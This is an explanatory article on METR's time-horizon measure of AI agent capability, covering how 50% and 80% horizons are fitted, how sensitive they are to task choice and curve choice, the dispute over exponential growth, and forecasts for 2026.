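An AI agent's time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives the agent a chosen chance of success, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025, and forecasters use it to judge how fast AI is advancing. Horizons at the two levels can differ greatly; in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour. Because a single curve is fitted to tasks of every length, better results on easy tasks can lower the 50% horizon.

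### From task results to a horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each of them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method METR used until mid-2026. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human by paying experts to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one expert needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the arithmetic mean is 2.5. As with ratios of errors, taking the geometric mean amounts to averaging logarithms.

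Thomas Kwa of METR estimates that using arithmetic means would raise the average times by about 25%. If every task became 25% longer, every horizon would too, so the ranking of the agents and the growth rate would stay the same. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the tasks have no usable human times and use an expert's estimate instead.

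Each agent then attempts each task six to eight times. Let Sₜ be its success rate on a task of length t. Related tasks form families of 1 to 20, and a task from a family of size F gets the weight

wₜ = 1/√F

If a family of one task has a weight of 1, a family of 16 tasks therefore has a total weight of 4. It would have a weight of 16 in a micro average and 1 in a macro average.

METR next fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of task length, to each agent's results:

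p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and the slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that maximise

Σ wₜ [Sₜ log p(t) + (1 − Sₜ) log(1 − p(t))]

which is minus the weighted log-loss. This expression is linear in Sₜ, so it makes no difference whether METR averages the attempts first or enters them one by one. The horizon at success level q follows from the curve:

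horizon at q = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

The 50% horizon is h, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the slope. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. With the same h and a slope of 0.9, it would be 2.6 hours.

The curve has only two parameters, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. Kwa notes that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at tasks it rarely solves, because the extra successes flatten the curve.

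### Tasks of the same length

METR's results include both the concentrated and the scattered failures seen with pass^k. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian measured the same effect across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. If success depended only on task length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts should have been all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

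Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length change the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose half the tasks of a given length are easier than the typical task and half are harder, each by 2 units of log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure).

| | Typical task has a 50% chance | Typical task has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Easier half | 88% | 97% |
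| Harder half | 12% | 35% |
| Average success rate | 50% | 66% |

Averaging the task difficulties and then applying the curve gives success rates of 50% and 80%, while applying the curve to each task and then averaging gives 50% and 66%. The second pair are the agent's expected success rates on random tasks of that length, and METR's curve estimates these because METR fits it to actual success rates. Differences in difficulty therefore flatten the curve and shorten the 80% horizon, but they don't change the 50% horizon as long as they are symmetric.

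### How better results can lower the horizon

In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much its horizons depended on such choices. The analysis focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then the agent with the longest 50% horizon. When METR counted all of the agent's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

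The cause is the log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If an agent succeeds on 90% of some short tasks, a curve that predicts 99.9% success has an average log-loss of 0.69 on those tasks, compared with 0.33 for a curve that predicts 90%. A few failures on trivial tasks are therefore enough to flatten the fitted curve. The suite also had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so there was little data to keep the flatter curve from predicting high success rates on long tasks.

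Slopes of about 0.6 and 0.95 reproduce the two pairs of horizons, and give these predictions:

| Task length | Real results (horizon 12 hours) | Short failures replaced (horizon 9 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 28% |

The second curve is higher up to about 5.5 hours and lower beyond that, even though the agent's results on long tasks haven't changed. An average success rate can't fall in this way, because turning a failure into a success always raises it. METR saw a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, the agent closest to the limit of the suite.

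An error in METR's software had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on large slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

### Choice of tasks, curve and human times

About 15% of the tasks were public. Leaving them out changed most agents' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a handful of long research tasks, which have a lot of influence on the estimate. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the gains are real.

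METR also tried about ten other ways of fitting the success rates. Some allowed for occasional failures on easy tasks, and some minimised squared error, which penalises confident mistakes less than log-loss does. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope for all agents predicted held-out task families best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that it did better than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures.

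METR was least sure about errors in the human times. It estimated that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that look longest are likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, so an agent gets credit for a 20-hour task that really takes less time. Capping every task at 8 hours lowered recent 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

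For a second estimate, METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizon changed as the noise grew, and extrapolated back to no noise at all. The table gives the results for Opus 4.6 in hours. The first column is calculated from METR's adjusted figures and percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 50% horizon, adjusted for noise | 80% horizon, adjusted for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
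| Logistic, one slope per agent (standard) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| The same with success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 1.4 |
| Logistic, one slope for all agents | 8.4 | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Weibull survival curve | 11.2 | 6.8 | 1.2 |

The adjustment brings the four curves close together, which is some reason to believe that the 12-hour figure was too high. But the extrapolation is unreliable, since adding about as much noise as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

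Accounting for failed human attempts has the opposite effect. METR ignores them because its experts often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

Almost all of these variations fall within METR's published uncertainty, which mainly reflects the choice of tasks. METR calculates it by repeatedly resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. A 20% difference between two agents' horizons therefore means very little. Errors common to all agents partly cancel in such comparisons, but Kwa still advises against reading anything into a difference of that size.

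### The dispute over the exponential trend

METR's best-known result is that the horizon of the leading agents has grown exponentially, doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 and faster since 2024. Some critics argue that the logistic curve makes this trend almost inevitable. One of them recovered it from each agent's overall success rate, using a fixed slope and no information about which tasks the agent had solved.

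A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that many other curves fit the success rates about as well and also produce an exponential trend. The researcher's example was a crude straight line in log task length.

The reply is right about the logistic curve, but the logarithmic scale matters. Suppose tasks are spread evenly on that scale between 1 minute and 16 hours. Each gain of ten percentage points in overall success moves the horizon a tenth of the way along the scale, which multiplies it by 960^0.1, or about 2. If an agent gains ten points every four months, its horizon doubles about every four months. Almost any S-shaped curve would give the same result.

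The scale cannot produce the steady gain. If each further ten points took longer than the last, growth on the chart would slow down. The fit does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, call the exponential growth "entirely empirical". In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, which could make the doubling time wrong.

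The critics have a better case on two other points. First, the horizon adds less information to the overall success rate than its units suggest. METR itself found that horizons calculated from overall scores were usually within 25% of those from the full data. Second, the original suite had only 14 tasks of 1 to 4 hours, the range in which the leading agents were improving during 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved roughly 60% of the tasks of 1 to 2 hours and none of those of 2 to 4 hours, and the fitted curve gave it a horizon of 59 minutes.

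Equal steps on the chart may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve considerably changes the horizons of GPT-4-era systems but barely affects those of the strongest systems. They warn that new flat or steep stretches could appear as evaluators add longer tasks.

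### Horizons in other domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to nine other benchmarks in July 2025. Leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions, about the same as on METR's own tasks. In visual computer use, where an agent works from what is on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved more slowly, with its horizon doubling about 0.6 times a year.

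A pooled horizon would describe none of these domains well. For example, suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 100 minutes in programming and 1 minute in computer use. If both domains have equal weight and a slope of 0.87, the agent's pooled 50% horizon is 10 minutes, but it succeeds on 88% of programming tasks of that length and 12% of computer-use tasks. Its pooled 80% horizon is about 36 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for programming alone.

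For several benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and could not estimate the slope, so it assumed the average slope from its own suite, about 0.6 per doubling of task length (0.87 in the units of the formulas above). For an agent that solves 80% of a set of one-hour tasks, a slope of 0.6 per doubling implies a horizon of 5 hours, but a slope of 1.2 implies 2.2 hours. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the true slope was much higher than 0.6, so the assumption made the estimated horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini too long.

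In some domains, task length hardly predicts difficulty. The length of a video had little effect on whether models could answer questions about it, and the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR recommends reporting a plain percentage in such cases.

Time horizons also depend on test conditions within a single domain. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without written reasoning.

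### Longer tasks in 2026

During 2026, agents became too capable for METR's task suite to measure reliably. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing an article in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly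 every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra had expected a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

Models did less well on the new open-ended tasks. In one, they designed evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The working-week horizon therefore applies to tasks with a checkable result, and a single horizon covering both kinds of task would have the same problem as the pooled horizon above.

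### Conclusions from the 50% and 80% horizons

The 50% horizon is the better guide to how fast capabilities are growing, because the curve is least sensitive to differences in difficulty at that point. Cotra's forecast and METR's original projection both use it, the latter projecting that agents would reach tasks that take one working month around 2030. It also matters for misuse by someone who can try many times and recognise success, such as a hacker looking for a way into a system.

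Conclusions about automation depend more on the 80% horizon. An agent that fails half the time needs someone to check everything it does, and Kwa points out that some work isn't worth automating below a success rate of 98%. This matters for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. In the discussion under *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), one reader used GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as evidence against AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress whose fastest curve reached 4 hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6 came out in early 2026 with an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. METR's alternative curves would at most double that, which is still well short of 4 hours, so this particular conclusion does not depend on the choice of curve.

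The choice of success level affects predicted dates less than the tenfold difference in horizons might suggest. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon and both double every 3.6 months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length a year later than the 50% horizon does. With a ratio of one to five, which was typical of earlier agents, the delay is about eight months.

The 80% horizon is also less stable when the tasks change. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons on METR's scale that Naam estimated from a different capability index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam concludes that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice.

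Much of the gap probably arises because real work is messier than benchmark tasks. But an 80% horizon can also fall sharply because of a few tasks that nobody could complete as given. If 15% of tasks are impossible at every length, an agent has to solve 94% of the others to succeed on 80% overall. With a slope of 0.87, this cuts the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, while the 50% horizon falls by only a third. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, the agent has no 80% horizon, however capable it is.
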